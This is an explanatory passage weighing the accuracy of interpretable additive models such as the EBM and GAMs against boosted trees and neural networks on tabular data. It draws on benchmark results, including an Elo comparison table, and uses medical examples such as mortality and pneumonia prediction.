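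The main reason to keep a complex model is accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues' boosted trees beat linear models on all three of their medical datasets, and an accurate prediction may matter more to a patient than a readable one. How much accuracy an additive model loses is an empirical question. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treated it as accepted that GAMs perform worse than more complex models, but later comparisons are more mixed.

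*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables, gives the EBM a clear disadvantage. The models below were all tuned and combined into ensembles. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average:

| Model | Elo rating | Best method's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 7.6% |
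| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |

As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 Elo points means an expected win rate of 91%. LightGBM leads the EBM by 240 points, so it should beat the EBM about 80% of the time. The wins are often modest, though. If the best method had an error of 10, these averages would correspond to errors of roughly 10.9 for LightGBM and 11.7 for the EBM.

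Tree ensembles aren't the most accurate choice either. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 datasets. A newer model called Kumo-Tabular leads it with 1,957 points and wins about 95% of its comparisons with the other methods. Someone who cares most about accuracy now has a reason to give up boosted trees, which would mean giving up TreeExplainer too.

Other results are more favourable to additive models. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither GAMs nor neural networks performed consistently better. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a model made of curves for single features and pairs of features on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods for predicting amounts and 7th of 32 for predicting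 classes.

They also tested their model on new cases from a region that was missing from the training data. It lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25 in $R^2$, the share of variance explained, but it falls to about 0.10 without two of the datasets. The model's accuracy comes partly from including every pair of features, since curves for single features alone did less well. For the mortality data, that would mean more than 3,000 pair terms, so an additive model can be competitive and still have too many terms to read.

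Whether an additive model is as accurate as a more complex one depends on the dataset. Chang and colleagues compared GAMs without pair terms with more complex models on ten datasets, and the EBM and an ordinary XGBoost model had the same average AUC, 0.866. In one set of intensive care records, however, a random forest reached 0.860 and the best GAM only 0.835. For the pneumonia patients, the additive models scored slightly higher. A hospital can compare both kinds of model by training them on its own records. If the additive model is as accurate, the hospital has little reason to use an ensemble that needs a separate explanation.
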